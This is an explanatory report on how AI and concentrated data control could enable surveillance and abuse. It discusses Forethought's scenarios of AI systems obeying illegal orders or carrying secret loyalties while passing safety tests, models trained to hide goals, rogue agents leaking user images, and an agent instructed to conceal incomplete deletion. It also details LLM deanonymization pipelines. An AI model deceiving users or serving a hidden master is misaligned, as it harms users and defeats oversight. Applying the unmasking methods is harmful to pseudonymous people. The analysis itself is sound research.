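# AI, Personal Data and Concentrated Power: How Powerful Individuals Could Misuse AI Systems

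## What the concern is and whom it is about

The concern is that one person or a small group could control both capable AI systems and large stores of personal data, and use them to watch, manipulate or punish people. Writers on the subject differ over whom to fear most. Joseph Jones, who teaches media ethics at West Virginia University, argued in Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* that the public should worry less about the technology than about who owns it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, focuses more on government. Its *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) attributes the danger to a combination of advanced software, computing power, plentiful and badly secured data, data brokers, and a risky political environment. Both pieces are opinion, and neither estimates how likely such misuse is.

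### Three ingredients

Personal data is information that relates to an identifiable person. It includes inferences as well as recorded facts. If a program concludes from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant, that conclusion is personal data about her, even if it is wrong. In this report, capable AI means software that can read text, images and recordings in bulk, draw conclusions from them, and use those conclusions to write messages or take actions. Concentrated control means that one person or a small group decides what an AI system does and what data it is given, with little outside check.

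Each of these is of limited use without the others. If a government collected ten million social media posts, an official who spent thirty seconds on each would need about 83,000 hours, or some forty working years, to read them. A keyword search is faster, but it misses slang, sarcasm and anyone who avoids the expected words. Most people could therefore count on what lawyers call practical obscurity, the protection people have when facts about them exist but take too much work to find and combine. AI reduces that work. Brookings, citing a Politico newsletter, noted that contractors to the US Department of Homeland Security advertise that they can scan millions of posts and have AI summarize the findings. These sales claims show what the buyers want, though they don't prove that the tools work.

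A language model without access to personal data can provide little reliable information about most private individuals, because it learns largely from published text. It may produce a fair biography of a senator but almost nothing reliable about the senator's neighbor. It can still guess, but computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* that such a guess only places the person in a class whose members behave a certain way on average. More data about the neighbor narrows the class but does not turn the guess into knowledge. An official who acts on a wrong guess can still do as much damage as one who acts on a right one.

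A hospital can hold millions of records and run a good model over them with little risk that a powerful person will misuse them, if auditors can see the queries, staff can refuse an improper order and a court can step in. Without those checks, whoever gives the orders controls the same equipment. Rulers have long had control without data or AI, but they have had to depend on clerks and informers.

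### Where the data sits

Personal data sits mainly in four places: government records, online platforms, the files of data brokers, and AI assistants.

Governments hold tax returns, benefit claims, health insurance files, immigration papers and police records. People have little choice about supplying these, and the entries usually carry a real name and an official number. That makes record linkage easy, meaning the joining of entries about the same person from separate databases. Agencies collect each file for a stated purpose, and the worry is that someone will use it for another. Venkatasubramanian's example is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which he describes as using medical and financial information that people gave the government under a promise of privacy. (The attempt to pool federal records under DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, raised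 the same worry on a larger scale.)

Platforms and device makers hold posts, private messages, searches, contacts, locations and sometimes sound and video from inside the home. Much of this data comes from people who never thought they were dealing with the company. In 2025 a jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had broken a California privacy law by recording health information from women who used Flo, a period-tracking app. Police have served warrants for recordings made by Amazon's Echo speakers, some made when nobody was addressing the device. Venkatasubramanian describes both cases in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and adds that his own household, which has loud political discussions, has unplugged its Echo. Data collection is still expanding. Open Terms Archive's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records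 that Instagram has extended its policy to cover what users do off Meta's products, including their in-person use of other companies' services.

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell personal data. They track people across apps and devices and, in Jones's account, sell bundled profiles to anyone willing to pay. A buyer doesn't need to run a platform or have the power to force anyone to hand over data. Officials call this data "commercially available information." Government agencies can also buy it, within legal limits that remain in dispute.

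The newest store of personal data is what people tell AI assistants or connect to them. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that users confide in chatbots about health, money, work and marriage, and that most of the major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. Some companies also use the conversations for advertising. Meta changed its privacy policy so that it can use what people type to its AI features to help choose the ads they see on its social networks (Gizmodo, *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*). A critic of the plan told Fortune (2025) that Meta can combine those conversations with all the other data it already has.

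### Personal agents

This store of personal data grew considerably in the autumn of 2026 because two large companies began offering personal agents to the public. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that splits a request into steps and carries them out using outside tools such as apps and websites. This is roughly the definition in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. Schroeder warns that the word "agent" misleads people because the program has no duty to act in its user's best interest.

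An AI agent that answers email and buys things needs access to the user's inbox and a way to pay. Meta's agent, Muse, came out in the United States in September and had reached Britain by late November. It can read and send email, fill out forms, negotiate bills and check out at online shops. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on September 29 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as noticing a rise in the user's internet bill and starting a refund request for a television that has dropped in price. The Japanese text of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), says a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

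Much of what an AI agent stores about people is its own inference. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes the internal instructions that Meta gives Muse, which users can open in a file browser. Every hour, Muse updates files on the user and on the people who appear in the user's chats and email, whether or not those people use Muse. The files cover how people met, what they quarrel about and who sides with whom. Meta instructs the agent to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to note which prompts work on them, giving the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Muse had about 4 million users at the time. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings, and said that Muse remembers what matters to people so it can help them, and that they can tell it to forget things. TIME found that forgetting does not necessarily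 erase the original message, and that the instructions forbid Muse from pointing this out.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that the company does not share Muse conversations, or the data on the agent's dedicated cloud computer, with its ad systems. This rule is stricter than the one for Meta's ordinary AI chats. Meta trains its models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out. To improve the product, it also collects lessons from individual agents after the agents have removed names and other identifying details. Meta has promised a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta could not read it, but it did not yet offer this version in early October.

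OpenAI's general terms date from May, four months before dots. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), data from connected services counts as user content, and the company may train its models on user content unless the user opts out. It personalizes ads only for people on its Free and Go plans. The terms are stricter for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. OpenAI does not use data taken directly from these services to train its general models or target ads, except when the data is in a conversation sent as feedback, pasted in by the user, or included in ChatGPT's response. The last exception looks wide, since a request to summarize an inbox puts the inbox's contents into a response. Users can close this exception by turning off model training. Disconnecting an app leaves existing chats and saved memories in place, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

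Two other clauses in OpenAI's privacy policy matter more for concentrated control than the rules on training. One lets the company share personal data with government authorities when the law requires it or when the company decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken the law or its terms. The other lets the data pass to a successor along with other assets if the company is sold, is reorganized or goes bankrupt, and even users who trust the current management have no say over who runs the successor.

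Both companies have put real work into safeguards. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program screens whatever it does online. Purchases inside ChatGPT also need the user's approval. These measures protect the user from thieves and the agent's mistakes, but they do little to protect the user from the company that runs the agent or a government that can compel that company. Encryption with keys held by the user would do more. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with Britain's data protection regulator, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Neither the regulator nor TIME has accused anyone at Meta of using a dossier against a user. The concern at this point is what the files would make possible.

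### The harms

Surveillance is the collection and analysis of information about what identifiable people do, say or believe, or whom they know. It can do harm before anyone acts on that information because people who expect to be monitored change their behavior, as the unplugged Echo suggests.

Manipulation means using knowledge about a person to influence what they think or do by methods they would object to if they knew about them. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. For example, a user may have asked for exercise reminders timed for the hour when they are most likely to comply. If a politician or lender uses the same data to time their own appeals, that is closer to manipulation.

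Targeted abuse means using a particular person's data to act against them. It includes blackmailing them, exposing their secrets, and denying them services such as a visa, a benefit payment or an account. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorists. The program, called "Catch and Revoke", links this surveillance to a penalty, the loss of a visa. Whether this is abuse depends on what counts as sympathy and whether the student can contest the finding.

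### Misuse and disobedience

All of these are harms of misuse, meaning that people use a working AI system to harm others. A separate body of research deals with systems that disobey their operators. The leak of ChatGPT users' images by "rogue" agents, which Barrett reported on in September 2026, exposed personal data, but it belongs in this second category because no one in charge had ordered it. The two problems need different remedies. Making a system more obedient helps against disobedience but, if anything, makes the system more useful to people who want to misuse it. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person's interests, is harder to classify. Such a system disobeys its official operators while obeying someone else, but it counts as misuse because a person put the loyalty there on purpose.

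### Who could hold such control

These people differ in how much power they have and how they got it. The examples here are hypothetical.

- A head of government can give orders to many agencies at once. A president might demand the tax and medical files of journalists who have criticized him.
- An agency chief commands one large store and the staff who work on it. The head of an immigration service might have software search applicants' posts for criticism of the government.
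- The owner of an AI company or a platform controls the system itself, including its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot and that users normally do not see. An owner might change those instructions before an election so that the chatbot favors one candidate.
- An official or employee with access may have no authority beyond a login. A police officer might look up where a former girlfriend has been driving.

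The officer has far less power than the president. But if nobody reviews the searches, the officer alone decides what the system does and what data it uses during a search, and that may be enough power to harm the woman concerned.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory and expert judgment can explain why AI might change what one person is able to do to others, but they can't show how often anyone does it. Experiments test whether a model can identify an anonymous writer or shift a voter's opinion under conditions the researchers chose. Studies of systems in use come closer to measuring real effects on real populations, though other factors usually influence the results too. A well-documented case proves that an abuse has happened but not how common it is, since the public hears mostly about people who got caught. Statutes and court disputes show what the law allows officials and owners to do, or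 where judges have yet to decide, but what officials and owners do in practice can be quite different.

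## The argument that AI lets fewer people do more harm, and how experts rate it

Anyone who has wanted to watch, manipulate or punish a large population has needed many helpers, who cost money, get tired, talk to their friends and sometimes refuse. If AI can do their work, a powerful person needs fewer of them. Part of this argument is about the cost of reading what people write and say, which is easy to check with arithmetic. The rest is about obedience and is much harder to test, since most of it concerns AI systems that do not exist yet.

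### The labor of watching

East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) is the usual example of how many people it takes to watch a population without AI. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. It also had 170,000 to 190,000 unofficial informers. Counting both, about one East German in 60 worked for the Stasi, although many of the employees guarded buildings, ran foreign spies or did office work.

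Digital communication made messages far cheaper to collect, because nobody has to open them by hand as they did letters. The cost of analyzing them did not fall as fast. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data the agency was collecting in bulk. James Ball, a journalist who worked on that story for the Guardian, recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) that the agency's director at the time, Keith Alexander, wanted to "collect it all", but the NSA could not analyze that much data in real time. Ball writes that the only result it could show Congress for billions of dollars was that it had caught one donation of $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali militant group. He sees the same problem in London, where there are cameras everywhere but hardly anyone watches the footage.

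The NSA may have had only one small success because there were few plots to find, so that result does not prove it was short of analysts. But an agency can store more than its staff can read, and a rough calculation shows how much more.

Suppose a government can collect 10,000 words a day from each of one million people, in messages, emails, posts and transcribed calls. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, which is everything collected from 12 people. The government would need about 83,000 full-time readers working every day. That is nearly as many people as the Stasi employed in East Germany, which had 16 times the population.

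AI companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The same day's text comes to about 13.3 billion tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model released in 2025, Google's published price was 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written. At those rates, reading the text would cost about $1,330 a day, and writing a 100-word note on each person would add about $53. The total would be roughly $500,000 a year. Paying 83,000 readers $30,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, about 5,000 times as much. Prices change quickly, but even at ten times these rates the bill would be about $5 million a year, which a big-city police department or a rich individual could afford.

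The calculation leaves out the cost of getting the data, transcribing speech, storing everything and paying engineers. It also assumes that the model's notes are useful. Suppose 100 of the million people are organizing something the government wants to stop, and the model flags all of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so the model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 1 percent. Checking 10,000 people by hand would undo much of the labor saving.

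A stronger model could reread that day's text from everyone flagged, though. At $3 per million tokens, thirty times the cheap rate, this would cost about $400. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this second check would clear the innocent, and how much it would cost to identify the person behind an anonymous account. A government that mainly wants to frighten people may also not care much about false alarms.

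Reading was only part of the Stasi's work. Its informers also sat in on meetings, made friends and reported back. Ball imagines AI taking over that work too. In his near-future hypothetical, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that post for months as residents of American cities and then join the private Signal and Telegram groups where people plan protests. This would get around encryption, because each persona is a member of the group and receives the messages like everyone else.

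Ball concludes that pervasive surveillance is now a matter of "policy and budget priorities alone", since the technology already exists. The arithmetic supports his point about budgets, at least for text that a government already holds. But "alone" goes too far, because getting the data can require a warrant, a purchase or a cooperative company. "Policy" also understates the obstacles posed by courts, legislatures and civil servants.

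### Why rulers need other people

A leader with the means to read everything still needs people to act on it. Someone has to freeze accounts, draft charges and make arrests, and any of these people can refuse, stall or call a reporter. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society.

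One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official carried out the order that evening, but the refusals made it public and politically damaging for Nixon. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, and employees have exposed wrongdoing by their companies.

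A ruler's opponents sometimes need very few active helpers. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups like these win when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, so plotters also depend on the passive cooperation of everyone who might step in.

The authors identify three ways AI could free a leader from this dependence. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and in some scenarios robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described all of this as far beyond existing AI but plausible within five to ten years, so their scenarios are predictions. They write about coups, which are much larger events than the misuse of personal data, and only some of their argument applies to both.

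### A workforce loyal to one leader

The first possibility is that AI systems replace the staff of an institution and obey whoever runs it. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But leaders have an interest in obedient systems and enough authority to push for them. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that prioritize presidential directives and make only minimal legal checks.

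This kind of obedience doesn't require personal data. A robot can follow an illegal order to surround a parliament without knowing anything about the people inside. Personal data becomes important when a leader wants to go after particular people. The report's point about such targeting is less dramatic, but it seems to me the most relevant one for personal data.

Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labor would let a leader do so, for instance by enforcing the law selectively against opponents.

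With enough AI labor, a tax agency that can audit only a small share of returns could go through ten years of filings by every journalist who has criticized the president, and most people's filings contain some mistake. A human auditor might notice that everyone on the list was a journalist and report it. An AI system would report it only if its developers had trained it to do so and nobody had since removed that training.

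### Secret loyalties

A leader could also use AI that is secretly loyal to them. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to do this. In its scenario, the company first replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive, who tells them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models help design the generation after that and pass the loyalty on, until it reaches systems that the company's customers, including the military, rely on.

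A secret loyalty is harder to build than a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would have to pursue its hidden master's interests in situations nobody had planned for, while also passing safety tests. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But the 2025 paper judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed.

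Giving a model a secret loyalty requires access to its training but no personal data, though the resulting model could supply a lot of personal data. If a personal agent like Meta's Muse or OpenAI's dots were secretly loyal to an executive, it could pass on its user's email to that executive or nudge the user's decisions, without a warrant, a data purchase or an employee who knew about it. There is no evidence that any agent does this.

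### Exclusive access

The remaining danger is that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Developing the most advanced models is expensive, so few organizations do it, and a government might centralize the work further on grounds of national security. Forethought expects the gap to widen if AI takes over AI research, because the leading project could then improve its models faster than its rivals could improve theirs. Executives or officials in that project could keep the strongest systems to themselves. Exclusive access would also make the other dangers worse. A head of state could ask the system how to get loyal AI into the army, and a chief executive could use it to hide an AI system's secret loyalty from auditors.

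The amount of personal data needed depends on the use. Designing weapons takes almost none. Hacking into military systems may take a little, to trick people into giving up passwords. Persuasion and political strategy could use a great deal. In the report's scenario of a coup from above, a head of state with sole use of a superhuman AI workforce wins elections through targeted influence campaigns, monitors the population and takes selected opponents to court. The head of state then uses a cyberattack blamed on a foreign power as an excuse for emergency powers. Experiments have begun to test whether personal data would make such campaigns much more persuasive, but the question is still open.

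Surveillance and selective enforcement, the parts of the argument that depend most on personal data, also need the least progress in AI. Language models already do work like sorting through messages and tax returns, whereas no one has access to a robot army. A person can doubt that AI will ever enable a coup in an established democracy and still worry about a leader who uses AI to find damaging information about every critic.

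### Objections

If a model flags 10,000 people for what they say, police officers still have to find them and courts still have to try them. Ball's scenario ends with mass arrests, which would take many officers. This is a good objection to the idea that making it easy to monitor what people say leads straight to mass repression. The objection is weaker for penalties that only require changing a database entry. An official can cancel a visa, stop a benefit or close an account from a desk, and software can do it to thousands of people. A government may also need to punish only a few people if everyone else knows that it could have picked them.

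Another objection is that institutions change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Applied to coups, their argument suggests that armies and ministries would take many years to hand over their work to AI, which leaves time to write rules.

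Forethought agrees that full automation won't happen overnight and that armies will be cautious, but argues that competition between armies, or a war or other emergency, could rush them. A leader also doesn't have to automate a whole government. A small unit with access to the right databases could do a lot of surveillance while the rest of the civil service carried on as before. Institutional slowness can also make misuse harder to stop, because legislatures and courts may take longer to restrain a new tool than one determined official takes to adopt it. Slow adoption is a strong objection to the scenarios that involve replacing soldiers and civil servants, but a much weaker one to those that involve surveillance.

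AI may also not remove the people who could refuse. Somebody has to connect the databases, maintain the servers and write the instructions. In a staff of 20, each person would know more about the whole operation than any one of 83,000 readers would, and a single leaker, like the contractor Edward Snowden, could expose all of it. But a leader can choose 20 people for their loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely, which is impossible with 83,000. So AI will probably make refusal rarer before it makes it impossible, and how much rarer depends on who hires the staff.

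Sharing AI widely would reduce the risks of exclusive access but create others. A model that helps an opposition party find holes in a government's computer systems could help a criminal gang do the same. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different capabilities. It would make general skills such as strategy and political analysis public wherever possible, since it sees little chance that sharing them would lead to catastrophe. It would use hacking skills to secure critical systems before sharing them more widely, and have several branches of government oversee weapons research. This approach is sensible but limited, and Forethought admits that offensive and defensive hacking are hard to tell apart.

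Sharing AI models also does less to reduce imbalances in personal data than in strategy or hacking, and it leaves most of the imbalance in place when only one side holds the records. A citizen with the same model as the tax agency still doesn't have the agency's records. Most citizens also wouldn't have the computing power to run the model on a million people at once, a limit the paper mentions.

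### What 272 experts thought

None of this shows how likely serious harm is, and there is no track record of AI-enabled takeovers from which to estimate it. One alternative is to ask people who work on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

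The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories. For each category in which they claimed expertise, panelists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no further safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Eighty panelists claimed expertise in the power centralization category.

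Power centralization ranked near the top in severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5, just behind dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which tied at 3.49. Without further safeguards, panelists gave it an average 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With safeguards, the estimate fell to 11 percent, making it one of only five categories above 10 percent. The estimate for competition between developers fell further, from about 17 percent to 7 percent. One panelist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When all panelists, whatever their expertise, named up to three risks that concerned them most, about 24 percent chose power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 27 percent.

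The 18 percent covers more than the chance of a dictatorship, because the category includes the concentration of power *and resources*, such as an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. The criteria for catastrophe included "authoritarian lock-in" and a "total surveillance state", but also more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, panelists who foresaw several types of harm were to go by the most severe. A panelist could therefore choose "catastrophic" because of financial loss alone.

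Some panelists' written comments suggest they were thinking along those lines. One pointed out that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Another worried that big companies would squeeze out startups and wipe out their investors. A third imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that used it for surveillance, which is very close to the concern about personal data. We can't tell from the average how many panelists had each of these in mind.

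The study is even less informative about surveillance and manipulation, because neither has its own category. Surveillance is grouped with disinformation and influence at scale, targeted manipulation of individuals is grouped with fraud and scams, and loss of privacy is in a third category. None of the three ranked in the top five for severity, but panelists gave each of them, like all 24 categories, a more than 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. About 22 percent of panelists put the category that includes surveillance among their top concerns, but that figure doesn't separate people worried about police cameras from people worried about Russian bots. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, lists surveillance among the biggest concerns for the national security sector in its account of the study.

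Panelists agreed that the users of AI systems are extremely vulnerable to power centralization, and that AI developers and governments should take the lead on most risks. Saeri and colleagues report that typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", the middle of the scale, while panelists disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Power centralization was one of the categories with more disagreement, which the researchers link to the lack of past cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the panel's average of 18 percent runs from about 12 to 25 percent, and individual answers varied more widely.

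These estimates may be too high. People who study AI risk for a living and volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than other experts. Panelists also rated only their own fields, where their concern may be greatest. The researchers acknowledge both problems and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a good record do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable. In addition, 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who live under governments that already practice mass surveillance might have answered differently.

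The study is good evidence that many informed people take concentrated power seriously and rank it alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but weak evidence for any particular percentage. It is not an independent check on the theory, since many panelists will have read the same arguments about loyal AI workforces and exclusive access, which may partly explain their agreement. The answers are also getting old because the last round ended in November 2025, ten months before Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents.

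## Experiments on identifying and profiling people

After a government flags an anonymous account, it still has to find out whose it is. Working out the real identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account is called deanonymization. It used to require either structured data or a patient investigator, so people who posted under invented names were fairly safe unless somebody cared a great deal about finding them. In 2026, several research groups measured how much of that protection remains.

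### Before language models

Removing names from data has never hidden people very well. Around 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out about 87 percent of Americans. An average ZIP code has fewer than 10,000 residents, while an 80-year span contains about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date, so most residents have a combination that no one else in their ZIP code has.

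People's tastes can identify them too. Netflix once released its subscribers' film ratings, without names, for a prize competition. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of these subscribers to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films and giving more weight to the obscure ones. They needed a formula built for the task and data already arranged in columns for film, rating and date.

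In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income with high accuracy from unstructured text such as forum posts. This is profiling, and it creates personal data about someone without necessarily naming them. A person still had to find the individual who fit the profile.

### From a profile to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated that last step. Researchers can't check an identification without knowing who the person is, but exposing people who have chosen to hide would harm them. The team therefore started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that would let a search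 find the user directly, but kept universities, rough ages, hobbies and mentions of colleagues.

The researchers gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web and asked it who the person was. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and it gave no answer for almost all the others. It correctly identified 67 percent of the people (its recall), and 90 percent of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while the authors think the same work could take a human investigator hours. At that price, trying to identify the owners of 10,000 flagged accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

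People who revealed less about themselves were harder to identify. On Reddit, a large collection of forums, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had posted in a careers forum, many of whom discussed software in general terms.

Two studies tried to identify people who really were anonymous. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by an AI interviewer, about how professionals use AI. Li (2026) points out in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that the script for the general workforce had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Li identified 6 of 24 scientists in the collection. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and their agent named 11. The researchers judged nine correct and rejected two because details in the transcript contradicted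 the person's academic profile. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the nine matches against the participants' real names, so they are well-supported guesses.

### The four stages

An agent that searches the web is hard to study because much of its success may come from the search engine, so the team also built a system with four separate stages and ran it on fixed sets of data. In the main test, the system started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An official who wanted to know what a particular critic writes under a pseudonym would also search from the person to the account.

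In the *extract* stage, a language model reads everything a user has posted and writes a short biographical summary. The *search* stage turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and selects the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile. In the *reason* stage, one model chooses the most likely account from this shortlist, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. To *calibrate* the system, the researchers have the model report its confidence, and they set a threshold below which the system makes no guess. A higher threshold loses some correct matches but removes more of the wrong ones.

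| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix formula | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The jump from 0.1 to 45.1 percent somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the old formula was designed for film ratings and here had to work with job titles and programming languages. The comparison with search alone is more informative. Searching with embeddings can find people who resemble each other, but noticing that two similar engineers worked in different cities requires reading the text.

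For other tests, the team split each user's Reddit history in two and treated the halves as different people. They therefore knew the correct matches for thousands of users without having to name anyone. When one half came from the main film forum and the other from smaller film forums, and the system was given only film reviews, it matched 2.8 percent of users at 99 percent precision. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3 percent of those who had mentioned a single film in both halves and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. When the halves were full comment histories separated by a year, it matched about a third of users at 99 percent precision.

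### How far the results carry over

The authors acknowledge that their subjects were probably easier to identify than most people. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity, and is likely to have left more clues even after the obvious ones are removed. Two halves of one person's history also resemble each other more than a careful person's official and secret accounts would. The reported recall is therefore probably too high. The authors argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other people, since a well-calibrated system should abstain when it has little evidence.

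Even if that is right, the system does worse when there are more candidate accounts. At 90 percent precision, it found 68 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. Each tenfold increase in candidates lowers the share found by about nine percentage points. If that trend continued, the system would find 45 percent among a million accounts and 27 percent among 100 million, but nobody has tested pools that large.

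It also does worse if many of the people it looks for have no account to find. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula. Let *p* be the share of people who do have a matching account. Let *R* be recall, *W* the share of those people for whom the system picks a wrong account, and *F* the share of everyone else for whom it picks any account at all. Then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

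As *p* shrinks, the last term dominates, and even a small *F* produces more wrong matches than right ones. The researchers nevertheless report that a simpler version of their system kept about 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require the system to guess wrongly for at most about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included about 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error that rare, so the 9 percent figure is best read as a conjecture.

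Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. Their evidence supports this for people who post a lot and have a public professional life. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gives a better idea of how exposed everyone else is. Wen and Li ran an identification attack on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The true figure may be higher, because they used a small model and counted only matches that public evidence confirmed. Still, a single interview doesn't seem to be enough to identify most working people.

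### Newer models

Later experiments suggest that this remaining protection is shrinking. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents that had only general instructions in plain English. Each agent had to find a subscriber among 1,000 from a few slightly inaccurate ratings. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time, the original formula 56 to 60 percent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53 percent. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. On tidy data, AI isn't always more accurate than the original formula, but the attack no longer takes an expert. In a separate test with made-up records, Claude 4.5 was asked only for ordinary analysis, not for names, but it linked anonymous data to the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

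To check the models' answers reliably, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The five best setups identified 47 to 48 percent of these people, and two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring them. When the researchers kept only the answers that the models marked as high confidence, the share of correct answers in the six strongest setups rose from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent.

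*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1, tested whether models could identify the author of a single text with no web access and no list of suspects. Some of the texts were 15,136 anonymous, never-published reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Hal Daumé III, who had helped run the conference, did this part himself so that his co-authors never saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time. It also gave the right username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older.

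Fable 5.2 can identify some writers because it has learned how they write and what they write about. It identified who wrote 69 percent of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 percent of comments by users who had not posted there. A single text still reveals little about someone who has published almost nothing. Prolific writers can't easily undo the threat, because deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have already learned from them.

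### Defenses

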